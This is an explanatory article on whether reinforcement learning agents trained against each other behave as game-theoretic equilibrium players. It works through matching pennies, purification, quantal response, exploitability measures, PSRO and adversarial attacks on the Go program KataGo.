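# Can reinforcement learning agents trained against each other be modelled as mutual predictors playing mixed strategies?

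## What the equilibrium model claims about learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn side by side, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Cicero, a program that reached human-level play in the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned partly in this way, by playing against itself.

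The equilibrium model is the usual way to predict what behaviour reinforcement learning agents will end up with when they are trained against each other. It comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on more than one party. In this model, the agents end up predicting one another correctly, each does the best it can given its predictions, and each randomises wherever an opponent could benefit from knowing its next move.

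### Agents, games and strategies

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a single agent interacting with its environment in a loop. The agent observes the environment's state and selects an action using its policy, the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward. As long as the environment follows fixed rules and the agent can see its state, at least one best policy involves no randomness, so an agent learning alone has no reason to act randomly except to explore.

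A game puts other agents into the environment. In the simplest kind, each agent picks one action without seeing the others' picks, and the combination of actions determines each agent's payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that such a game is a reinforcement-learning environment with one state and one step. The payoff is the reward. A pure strategy fixes the action, while a mixed strategy chooses it at random with set probabilities. With only one state, every policy is a pure or mixed strategy. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which need not be true in a general-sum game.

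An agent's best response is a strategy that earns it the most, given the other agents' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with Garrido-Merchán's numbers, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either action, since it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. The equilibrium model predicts no randomness here, because a defector loses nothing by being predictable.

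The forecast so far is for a single round, the stage game. In a repeated game, agents play many rounds and can react to the past, so the forecast may change completely. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and suppose a reward one round later counts for γ times as much as a reward now. Cooperating forever yields a total of 3/(1 − γ). Defecting first yields 5 + γ/(1 − γ), because both agents defect in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium exactly when γ is at least 1/2. With the same payoff table, changing γ in the configuration file from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the better choice from defecting (5.67 to 5.0) to cooperating (7.5 to 6.5).

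According to the folk theorem in game theory, sufficiently patient agents in this repeated game can sustain in equilibrium nearly any pair of average payoffs that is feasible given the table and gives each agent more than 1. Predicting that the agents will reach an equilibrium therefore rules out very little.

### Why other learners make the environment move

From where one agent stands, the other agents are part of the environment. Murphy writes this down as a formula. With two agents it comes to

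P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T holds the true rules of the game (the chance of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a and b) and π is the other agent's policy. The first agent experiences only the left-hand side, an average over whatever the other one happens to do.

If π stays fixed, so does the average, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán shows that the solution to that problem is a best response. If the other agent is learning, π changes during training. The left-hand side then changes too, although the rules in T stay the same, so the environment becomes non-stationary.

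In the stag hunt, hunting stag pays 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 1 if not, while hunting hare always pays 3. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. An agent that plays a thousand rounds with a partner who hunts stag 90 percent of the time correctly learns that stag is better. If further training lowers the partner's rate to 50 percent, an agent still relying on those rounds will choose the wrong action. An independent learner, which treats the other agents as a fixed environment, cannot represent this change in its partner.

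In *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Vidal describes this as a moving target, but adds that the target moves according to the other agents' learning rules rather than at random. This helps the forecaster, because someone wrote those rules and the forecaster can study them.

### Two claims in one model

The equilibrium model runs together two claims that can come apart.

The prediction claim is that each agent correctly predicts the others' strategies and plays a best response to its prediction. The mixing claim is that each agent randomises where being predictable would lower its payoff. Either claim can hold without the other. An agent with a built-in source of randomness can satisfy the mixing claim without predicting anything, and two agents that defect in the prisoner's dilemma satisfy the prediction claim without randomising.

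The prediction claim is the one that implies equilibrium. Let Row play strategy x and Column play strategy y.

1. Row predicts correctly, so Row's prediction is y.
2. Row plays a best response to its prediction, so x is a best response to y.
3. By the same two steps for Column, y is a best response to x.
4. Each strategy is a best response to the other, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

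Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, open with this argument and stress how few assumptions it needs. Each player must be rational, know its own payoffs and know what the others play. Players do not need to know each other's payoffs, and Row does not need to know that Column knows what Row plays. If the players randomise, each must know the other's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

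The argument is valid, so the model depends on its premise that the players' predictions are correct. This premise is hard to justify even for idealised reasoners. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) proves that two natural assumptions, that all players know that all are rational and that all know that everyone's beliefs will turn out correct, can contradict each other in some games, though they are consistent in two-player zero-sum games. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, also get a positive result for two-player zero-sum games, without requiring knowledge of the other player's rationality or beliefs. They assume instead that the actions a player might plausibly take are all best responses to some common belief about the opponent, and that plausible actions stay plausible after one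 discards the implausible ones. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, these conditions single out the actions that the Nash equilibrium uses.

These results, however, concern players who reason about a game, and a trained network may never have represented the game at all. Vidal makes the general point that solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium describe how smart, well-informed people would act, and do not necessarily explain how machine learners behave. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes two readings of equilibrium. Game theorists treat it as a consistency condition, a strategy profile consistent with the agents being rational, with no guarantee that agents will reach it. Reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the point where training converges. The equilibrium model needs the second reading, but the four-line proof supports only the first. Whether training converges to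 an equilibrium depends on the learning rule, and even agents that update explicit beliefs by Bayes' rule need favourable starting beliefs.

### Matching pennies

An equilibrium requires mixed strategies when there is no set of pure strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In matching pennies, Row and Column each show Heads or Tails. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

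| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one the loser wants to switch. From Heads-Heads, Column moves to Tails, then Row moves to Tails, then Column moves back to Heads, and then Row does too, which returns them to Heads-Heads.

Now let the agents randomise. Write *p* for the probability that Row shows Heads and *q* for the probability that Column does. The derivation in Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, goes as follows. Row's expected payoff from Heads is

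*q* · 1 + (1 − *q*) · (−1) = 2*q* − 1

and from Tails it is

*q* · (−1) + (1 − *q*) · 1 = 1 − 2*q*.

If *q* is above 1/2, Heads gives Row a higher expected payoff, so Row's only best response is to play Heads every time. But Column's best response to that is to play Tails every time, which makes *q* equal to 0 and contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning with Heads and Tails swapped rules out *q* below 1/2, so *q* must be 1/2. Column's payoffs have the same form with the signs reversed, so *p* is also 1/2, and each agent's average payoff is 0.

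A predictable player can be exploited. If Row shows Heads 60 percent of the time and Column notices, Column can show Tails every time, and Row then loses 0.2 per round on average. If Row shows Heads 50 percent of the time, Column has no bias to exploit, and Row averages 0 whatever Column does.

### When one side's payoffs set the other side's mix

The symmetry of matching pennies hides the strangest part of the model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses an asymmetric version from Goeree and Holt's 2001 experiment with human subjects. Row still wants to match and Column still wants to differ, but one of Row's prizes is *k*, a number above 1 that the designer can raise.

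| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

As before, every cell leaves somebody wanting to switch, so any equilibrium must be mixed. Let *p* be the probability of Top and *q* the probability of Left. For Row to be willing to mix, its two actions must pay the same. Top pays *kq* + (1 − *q*) and Bottom pays *q* + 2(1 − *q*). Setting them equal:

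*kq* + 1 − *q* = 2 − *q*, so *kq* = 1 and *q* = 1/*k*.

For Column to be willing to mix, Left and Right must pay the same. Left pays *p* + 2(1 − *p*) and Right pays 2*p* + (1 − *p*):

2 − *p* = 1 + *p*, so *p* = 1/2.

Row plays Top half the time whatever the value of *k*, but Column's strategy depends on *k*. At *k* = 2, the game is matching pennies with payoffs in different units, and Column plays Left half the time. At *k* = 8, Column plays Left one time in eight.

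This runs against a very common way of forecasting trained agents, which is to look at what the reward function pays for and expect more of it. Here the designer quadruples Row's prize for Top, from 2 to 8, and the model predicts no change in how often Row plays Top. The reasoning is that any extra enthusiasm for Top would drive Column away from Left until the enthusiasm had nothing left to feed on. Top-Left comes up in a quarter of rounds at *k* = 2 and in a sixteenth at *k* = 8, and Row's average payoff creeps from 1.5 to 1.875. (Language models, like Goeree and Holt's human subjects, play Top more often when its prize rises.)

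A further problem for the mixing claim is that Row can guarantee its equilibrium payoff without playing its equilibrium mix. Suppose Row randomises only to protect itself, and picks the *p* with the best worst-case payoff. Row earns 1 + *p*(*k* − 1) against Left and 2 − *p* against Right. The two are equal at *p* = 1/*k*, where Row earns 2 − 1/*k* whatever Column does, which is exactly its equilibrium payoff. At *k* = 4, playing Top a quarter of the time therefore guarantees 1.75. The equilibrium mix of one half also earns 1.75 when Column plays Left a quarter of the time, but it earns just 1.5 if Column always plays Right.

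In two-player zero-sum games, including matching pennies, the strategy that protects a player from exploitation is also an equilibrium strategy. In this game, the two strategies differ when *k* is not 2. Assuming that an agent will randomise so that nobody can exploit it gives a forecast of 1/*k*, while the equilibrium model gives 1/2.

### The indifference puzzle

Both derivations obtain the opponent's mix by making Row indifferent between its actions. But this doesn't explain why Row, being indifferent, should mix in the right proportions, or at all.

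Row's own reward gives it no reason to choose the equilibrium mix over any other. Its expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its pure strategies, so when those are equal, every mix has the same expected payoff. Osborne concludes that in games with two players and two actions each, a strategy that gives both actions positive probability is never the unique best response, because either it is not a best response or every strategy is one. In matching pennies, if Column shows Heads half the time, Row's expected payoff is 0 whether it shows Heads 50 percent of the time, 90 percent of the time or every time.

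At the equilibrium, each player's expected reward is the same whatever policy it plays, as long as the other player's policy stays fixed. This is a curiosity for a reasoning player but a practical problem for a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its policy in response to reward. If noise in the sampled rewards moves Row's policy from 50 percent to 60 while Column's stays fixed, Row's average reward does not change, so something other than Row's own reward has to keep Row at the equilibrium.

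Column's response is the most obvious mechanism that could move Row back to half-half. Once Row plays Heads 60 percent of the time, Column gains by showing Tails more often, and Row's resulting losses give it a reason to change. But this pressure arrives late, and it pushes Row towards Tails without any special pull towards one half. Whether the agents then converge on the equilibrium, circle it or spiral away depends on how they learn. Another possible mechanism is a term in the training objective that rewards randomness itself. In either case, a forecaster who predicts half-half is relying on a mechanism that the payoff table does not contain.

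Aumann and Brandenburger offer a reading on which the puzzle more or less dissolves. Perhaps nobody tosses a coin. Each player picks a definite action, for whatever reason, and the "mix" is the other player's uncertainty about which. They prove that if two players know the game, know that both are rational, and know each other's probability estimates, those estimates form a Nash equilibrium. The idea of the proof is short. If Column thinks Row might play Top, then Column, knowing that Row is rational and knowing what Row expects, must think Top is optimal for Row given those expectations. The same holds for every action that either player considers possible. (With three or more players the conditions are much stronger. The players' beliefs must come from a common starting point, and their estimates must be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and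 so on.)

Under this interpretation, a fully deterministic agent can fit the model as long as its opponents cannot predict its actions. That condition is hard to meet for agents that play the same opponent millions of times in training.

### What a forecaster has to find out

The payoff table is therefore only the beginning. Faced with a particular set of agents, a forecaster has to answer at least these questions:

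- What does each agent's reward actually depend on, and how many agents are there? The case for the model is strongest with two agents and zero-sum rewards. Elsewhere there may be several equilibria, and the forecast has to name one.
- Is it one round or many, and can the agents remember? With memory and enough patience, outcomes that are impossible in the stage game become equilibria.
- Would being predictable cost anyone anything? If pure strategies already fit together, as in the prisoner's dilemma, there may be no mixing to forecast.
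- If it would, where is the randomness supposed to come from? A learner that always takes its highest-valued action cannot represent a half-half policy, however long it trains.
- Which agents are still learning? Against a frozen opponent some best response is always pure, so an agent trained that way may come out entirely predictable.
- What does each learner respond to: the others' past actions, its own reward, or a model of how the others will change? And does it take into account that they are responding to it?
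- Do the agents choose independently? The calculations above multiply *p* by *q*, and that is wrong if the two agents are copies drawing on the same random numbers, or if one can predict the other's draw.
- What measurement would show that the forecast had failed? Average reward will not do it. Two agents in matching pennies that chase each other round the four cells forever, spending equal time in each, also average zero.

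## Locating the randomness and measuring exploitability

When a game's equilibrium is mixed, "the agent plays half-half" can describe four different systems. In matching pennies, all four would play Heads in half of the rounds, but they differ in who could have predicted the agent's next move.

### Four places for the randomness

The most obvious place to locate the randomness is in the action probabilities of a single policy. The network outputs 0.5 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails, and the program draws a fresh random number every round. An opponent with a full copy of the network still only breaks even, provided it cannot see the random numbers.

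The randomness can instead come from a distribution over a population of policies. For example, half the policies might always show Heads and half always show Tails, with the operator drawing one at random before each match. In a one-round match, this is equivalent to a single policy that tosses a coin. In a hundred-round match, the opponent can predict the last ninety-nine moves from the first. By Kuhn's theorem, if a player remembers its own moves and observations, any random choice among complete plans has an equivalent strategy that randomises move by move. Here, that strategy is to toss a coin in round one and repeat the result in every later round, which is far worse than tossing a new coin each round.

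Sometimes the half-half mix exists only as an average over training. Row's policy may swing from always Heads to always Tails and back, so the policies average half-half although none of them randomises. Anyone who deploys the last saved copy is therefore deploying a pure strategy. Under some learning rules, the average approaches equilibrium although the latest policy never does. Playing the average requires either keeping the old copies and drawing among them, or training a second network to imitate their combined behaviour.

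Aumann and Brandenburger describe the remaining possibility, in which each agent picks a definite action and the "mix" is its opponent's uncertainty about which one. A deterministic agent fits this description if it acts on something its opponent cannot see.

The way to tell which case applies is to check whether the next action is predictable from what the opponent can observe. Counting actions is not enough. An agent that plays rock, paper, scissors in strict rotation uses each action exactly a third of the time, as the equilibrium requires, but loses every round to an opponent that knows the pattern. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) includes such a program among its test opponents. Another of its programs follows a De Bruijn sequence, in which every short run of moves appears equally often. That program would also pass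 a frequency test on pairs of moves, but an opponent with a copy of the sequence can beat it every round.

### Purification: private reasons in place of coins

An indifferent player has no reason to mix in the equilibrium proportions, or to mix at all. John Harsanyi's *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973) answered this puzzle with an argument now called purification, which removes the indifference by giving each player small private reasons to prefer one action.

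For example, suppose Row's prize for Top-Left in the asymmetric version of matching pennies is *k* = 4, and *p* and *q* are again the probabilities of Top and Left. Row's expected payoff is then 4*q* − 1 higher from Top than from Bottom, and Column's is 1 − 2*p* higher from Left than from Right. The equilibrium is *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/4.

1. Before each round, Row receives a private bonus *a* for playing Top, drawn evenly from the range −ε to ε. Column receives an independent bonus *b* for playing Left, drawn in the same way. Each player sees its own bonus and knows only the range of the other's.
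2. Row plays Top whenever 4*q* − 1 + *a* is above zero. Given its bonus, Row strictly prefers one action, except at a single value of *a* that has probability zero.
3. Column cannot see *a*. From Column's side, Row plays Top with probability *p* = 1/2 + (4*q* − 1)/(2ε).
4. By the same reasoning, Row expects Left with probability *q* = 1/2 + (1 − 2*p*)/(2ε).
5. Solving the two equations gives *p* = 1/2 + ε/(4 + 2ε²) and *q* = (1 + ε²)/(4 + 2ε²).

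With ε = 1, Row plays Top two thirds of the time and Column plays Left one third of the time. With ε = 0.1, the figures are 0.525 and 0.251, and as ε approaches 0 they converge to the equilibrium's 1/2 and 1/4. Neither player randomizes, because the proportions come from where each player's threshold falls in the range of possible bonuses. Harsanyi's theorem extends this to the mixed equilibria of almost all finite games, as long as the players' bonuses are independent.

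Purification can explain the behaviour of trained agents only if something varies from round to round, affects the agent's choice and stays hidden from the opponent. A forecaster can check these conditions. A hand of cards meets all three, so a poker program could bluff with certain hands, never randomize, and still be hard to predict. A round counter fails the third, because the opponent can count rounds too. In a bare matrix game, both agents usually see the same history, so neither has private information to act on. The theorem also describes equilibria of the disturbed game but doesn't guarantee that learning would find them.

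### Randomness that training adds for its own reasons

Learning agents often randomise for reasons unrelated to being predictable. One reason is exploration, which means trying actions that look inferior in case they turn out better. With two actions and an exploration rate of 10 percent, an agent that prefers Heads still plays Tails in 5 percent of rounds. Developers commonly switch exploration off at deployment, and the agent then plays only Heads.

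An entropy bonus has a more lasting effect. It adds a reward for spreading probability across actions, usually to stop a policy from committing too early. If *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, the agent maximises

Σ_a π(*a*) *u*(*a*) − τ Σ_a π(*a*) ln π(*a*)

where τ is the weight of the bonus. Setting the derivatives equal across actions gives a unique solution, in which π(*a*) is proportional to exp(*u*(*a*)/τ). Unlike a player facing plain indifference, this agent has exactly one best policy, and it is always mixed.

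Suppose that all the agents in a game optimise in this way and that each faces the others' actual probabilities. They are then at a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced for players who make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its standard form, player *i* chooses action *a* with probability

σ_i(*a*) = exp(λ *u*_i(*a*, σ_−i)) / Σ_b exp(λ *u*_i(*b*, σ_−i))

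where σ_−i stands for the other players' strategies and λ is 1/τ. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The agents still predict each other correctly, and only the best response has gone soft.

In the asymmetric game with *k* = 4, solving the pair of equations numerically gives:

| Bonus weight τ | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
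| 1 | 66% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 25% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 25% |

So the bonus systematically pulls Row towards the action with the big prize, and human subjects depart from the equilibrium in the same direction in this game. A forecaster who knows τ can put it into the formula, but the scale of the payoffs matters too, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving τ. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a τ of 1 produces about 23 percent cooperation, compared with none in the Nash equilibrium.

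Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are poor games for detecting any of this. Their symmetry makes the quantal response equilibrium uniform at every value of τ, and a network that has learned nothing may well output uniform probabilities too, so an agent's uniform play is very weak evidence that it has learned the equilibrium.

### What exploitability measures

A stronger test asks what an opponent could take. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy π is

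max over π′ of *u*_opp(π, π′) − *v*

where *u*_opp is the opponent's expected payoff and *v* is its payoff at equilibrium. The Row agent that shows Heads 60 percent of the time in matching pennies loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round to constant Tails. Since *v* is 0, its exploitability is 0.2. For any probability *p* of Heads it is |2*p* − 1|, which runs from 0 for the even mix to 1 for a pure strategy.

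Researchers measure how exploitable a pair of agents is by adding up what each could gain by switching to a best response. This total, called NashConv, is zero exactly when the pair is at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Row shows Heads 60 percent of the time and Column 30 percent. Row's average payoff is −0.08, close to a draw, but Row could gain 0.48 by always showing Tails and Column could gain 0.12 by doing the same, so NashConv is 0.6.

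Nobody can search through every possible opponent in a large game, so researchers usually freeze the agent and train a new one against it. Since the frozen agent is part of a fixed environment, this is ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the method to Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version, the trained exploiters earned an average of about 1.0 unit against a copy of Solly saved after 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against later copies.

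That figure is a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, because exploitability is the most Solly could lose to any opponent and a trained exploiter is only one opponent. A low figure can come from a robust agent or a weak exploiter. The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 could therefore mean that Solly had improved, that its remaining weaknesses were harder for a small network to find, or both.

The rock-paper-scissors benchmark shows roughly how much the choice of exploiter matters. Lanctot and colleagues estimated the exploitability of 43 programs in two ways, over matches of 1,000 rounds with one point per win. The average was 316 points when they used the most damaging opponent among the 43 programs, and 420 when they trained eight learners against each program and kept the best result. Both numbers are lower bounds on exploitability, and the first is about a quarter lower than the second.

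Sampling noise, by contrast, inflates measured exploitability. A uniformly random player has an exploitability of zero, but its measured value in the benchmark was 9.3 points because the maximum of 43 noisy averages tends to be above zero.

### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

Most of the 43 programs are entries from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. The benchmark's score is an agent's average return against this population, minus the most that any member wins from the agent.

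| Player | Average return | Most lost to one program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner of the second competition) | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| PopRL (trained on the population) | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Best regret-minimising learner | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Uniformly random | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| A2C | 0.2 | 9.8 | −9.7 |
| Q-learning, ten-round memory | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| DQN | −194.5 | 693.1 | −887.6 |
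| Q-learning, one-round memory | −531.3 | 994.5 | −1,525.8 |

(The published table gives ten-round Q-learning a score of 8.1, which does not follow from the other two columns.)

A2C, DQN and Q-learning are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Here each trained against another agent of its own type, which is the situation the equilibrium model describes. Two of the four agents in the table appear to fit the model, since they earn about nothing and lose about as little as the random player does.

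The Q-learning agent with a ten-round memory may be hard to exploit mainly because it learned so little. With nine possible outcomes per round, a ten-round memory distinguishes about 3.5 billion situations. The agent trained for at most a million matches of 1,000 rounds, so it cannot have encountered even a third of them. With a one-round memory, the same algorithm had only nine situations to learn and ample experience of each, and it lost nearly every round to its worst opponent.

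Added randomness has a similar effect. One variant of DQN samples its actions, and a temperature setting flattens the probabilities, much as τ does in the quantal response formula. At temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, the agent lost 516, 164, 52 and 11 points to its worst-case opponent. Most of the apparent approach to equilibrium comes from a setting the developer chose.

The best programs in the benchmark score by predicting their opponents' moves, whereas equilibrium play is safe but gains nothing on average. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several forecasts of the opponent's next move, works out responses to each (including responses to an opponent who anticipates the response), and plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. Greenberg extends the same design. A neural network trained on the competition entries predicted their next moves with 48 to 94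 percent accuracy, compared with the 33 percent expected against an equilibrium player.

Of the learning agents, PopRL came closest. It trains partly against the 43 programs and partly against a copy of itself that searches for its weaknesses. But it trained on the same programs later used to score it. When the researchers held ten programs out of a simpler agent's training, that agent's return fell from about 220 against the full population to between 120 and 130 against the ten.

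### Training against a population

PopRL borrows from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an older method designed around a growing population of policies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It works as follows.

1. Give each player a single policy that acts uniformly at random, and estimate the payoffs by simulation.
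2. From the table of payoffs between existing policies, compute a meta-strategy for each player: a probability for each policy in its population.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. In every episode, draw the opponent's policy from the opponent's meta-strategy and keep it frozen.
4. Add the new policies to the populations, simulate the missing payoffs, and return to step 2.

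The rule in step 2 determines which learning algorithm results. Putting all the weight on the opponent's newest policy, the one still in training, gives independent learning. Spreading it evenly over the earlier policies gives fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the average of the opponent's past policies. Using a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table gives double oracle, which is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of a finite two-player game if every best response is exact.

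Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Suppose both players start with only Rock. The best response is Paper, which is added to the table. The equilibrium of the game with Rock and Paper is to play Paper, so the next best response is Scissors. The table now contains the whole game, its equilibrium is to play each move with probability 1/3, and the process stops. If each new policy had responded only to the one before it, the sequence would have cycled through Rock, Paper and Scissors forever.

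In this method, the population as a whole plays the mixed strategy. Any single member may be perfectly predictable, so it matters whether the developers deploy the whole mixture or only its newest member.

It also matters that PSRO draws a policy only once per game. Lanctot and colleagues compared it with neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its past behaviour separately for each situation, in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play reached a lower level in the end. They attribute this to more accurate mixing at decisions deep in the game. By Kuhn's theorem, randomising over whole policies can in principle produce any such mixing, but a small set may not include the policies needed. PSRO did earn more against weak fixed opponents.

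The same paper contains a cheap test for a failure that self-play scores conceal. Train two agents together, then repeat the training several times with different random seeds. Pair the first agent of each run with the second agent of every run and record the pair's average reward. If *D* is the average for agents that trained together and *O* is the average for strangers, the proportional loss is (*D* − *O*)/*D*. The researchers call the pattern joint-policy correlation. They ran the test on independent learners, and on a parallel approximation of PSRO with ten levels of policies:

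| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss with PSRO variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, map small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

In laser tag, an agent could lose a third or even most of its reward when it played with an identically trained agent it had not met in training, because the agents had adapted to their particular partners. The loss disappeared in tasks such as gathering apples, where success hardly depended on the partner.

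The test doesn't prove that the original pairs were out of equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so two agents from different runs would still be at equilibrium if both runs had reached one. But laser tag is not zero-sum, because the tagged agent loses no points, and different runs may have reached different equilibria whose strategies do badly when paired. Even then, the payoffs alone would not determine how the agents play, and a prediction that is right about a training partner could be badly wrong about the next opponent.

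Deploying only the newest policy from the PSRO variant raised the loss on small2 from 5.5 to 14.7 percent but lowered it on small4 from 15.0 to 11.8 percent, so keeping the mixture does not always help.

### Adversarial policies in Go

Go provides the most striking evidence that strong self-play agents can be far from equilibrium. The players see the whole board and alternate moves, so optimal play needs no randomness. Any failure in Go concerns the best-response part of the model, not the mixing.

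KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing itself and at normal settings has long been stronger than any human. Computing its exploitability exactly is infeasible because Go has about 10^172 possible positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters instead. Each exploiter played a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so in effect it had a good model of KataGo, while KataGo had no model of the exploiter. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the exploiter's win rate rose.

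The resulting adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after using less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. An agent playing an equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games if the players swapped colours, so KataGo's strategy was far from an equilibrium.

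The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect and the adversary captures. KataGo had little incentive to learn to protect such rings when it trained against copies of itself, because they never attacked in this way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three remedies, each time training fresh adversaries against the repaired program.

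KataGo's developer had already added some training games that began from positions featuring the ring. The updated program never lost to the original adversary, but further training, with 8 percent as much compute as the defence had used, raised that adversary's win rate to 92 percent. Another ring attack won 56 percent of games against a May 2024 version that examined 65,536 positions per move.

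The second remedy alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a newly trained one won 81 percent of games against it when the program examined 512 positions per move. This new adversary used less than 5 percent of the program's compute. It won only 4 percent when the program examined 4,096 positions, so the training gave some protection. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42 percent at 65,536 positions.

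For the third remedy, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines local patterns on the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A ring attack still beat the new program in 78 percent of games. The researchers suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since a single opponent with the same blind spots may never expose them.

Ju, Wu and colleagues report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that a network alternating the two designs did better, cutting the success rate of the ring attack from 70 to 24 percent. However, they measured this on 24 stored games from the original adversary and did not train a new one. Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, but that the defences fail when the attacker can adapt, so the lower rate probably overstates the network's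 robustness.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest that population methods such as PSRO might discover these weaknesses during training. Experiments on a fighting game in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) partly support this. Agents from PSRO and from league training, which also maintains a varied set of opponents, were generally harder to exploit than an agent trained in single-player mode. However, trained exploiters still won more than half of their games against every agent, and human players could beat the agents fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing low kicks well.

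KataGo released strong new networks in March and April 2026, all newer than the versions in these attack experiments. Their strength ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, and the ring attack could not have been predicted from ratings of that kind either.

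## Forecasting agents that respond to past frequencies

KataGo faced no opponents in training that attacked large rings of stones, and it played as if it would never face one. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950 to solve zero-sum games, builds the assumption that opponents will play as they have before into an explicit learning rule. Each agent models its opponent as drawing actions from a fixed mixed strategy, and estimates that strategy by counting the opponent's past actions.

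1. Keep a count of every action the opponent has taken. Begin with small invented counts, so that there is a prediction for the first round.
2. Divide each count by the total, and treat the results as the opponent's probabilities.
3. Play the action with the highest expected payoff against those probabilities.
4. Add the opponent's actual action to the counts, and return to step 2.

An agent of this kind plays a best response to its prediction and never randomises, except perhaps to break a tie. It is therefore a good test of whether prediction alone can produce mixed-strategy behaviour.

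### Twelve rounds of matching pennies

Suppose Row, who wins if the coins match, starts with counts of 1.5 Heads and 2 Tails for Column, and Column starts with 2 Heads and 1.5 Tails for Row. (The halves prevent ties.)

| Round | Row's estimate that Column shows Heads | Column's estimate that Row shows Heads | Row | Column | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% | Tails | Tails | Row |
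| 2 | 33% | 44% | Tails | Heads | Column |
| 3 | 45% | 36% | Tails | Heads | Column |
| 4 | 54% | 31% | Heads | Heads | Row |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | Heads | Heads | Row |
| 6 | 65% | 47% | Heads | Heads | Row |
| 7 | 68% | 53% | Heads | Tails | Column |
| 8 | 62% | 57% | Heads | Tails | Column |
| 9 | 57% | 61% | Heads | Tails | Column |
| 10 | 52% | 64% | Heads | Tails | Column |
| 11 | 48% | 67% | Tails | Tails | Row |
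| 12 | 45% | 62% | Tails | Tails | Row |

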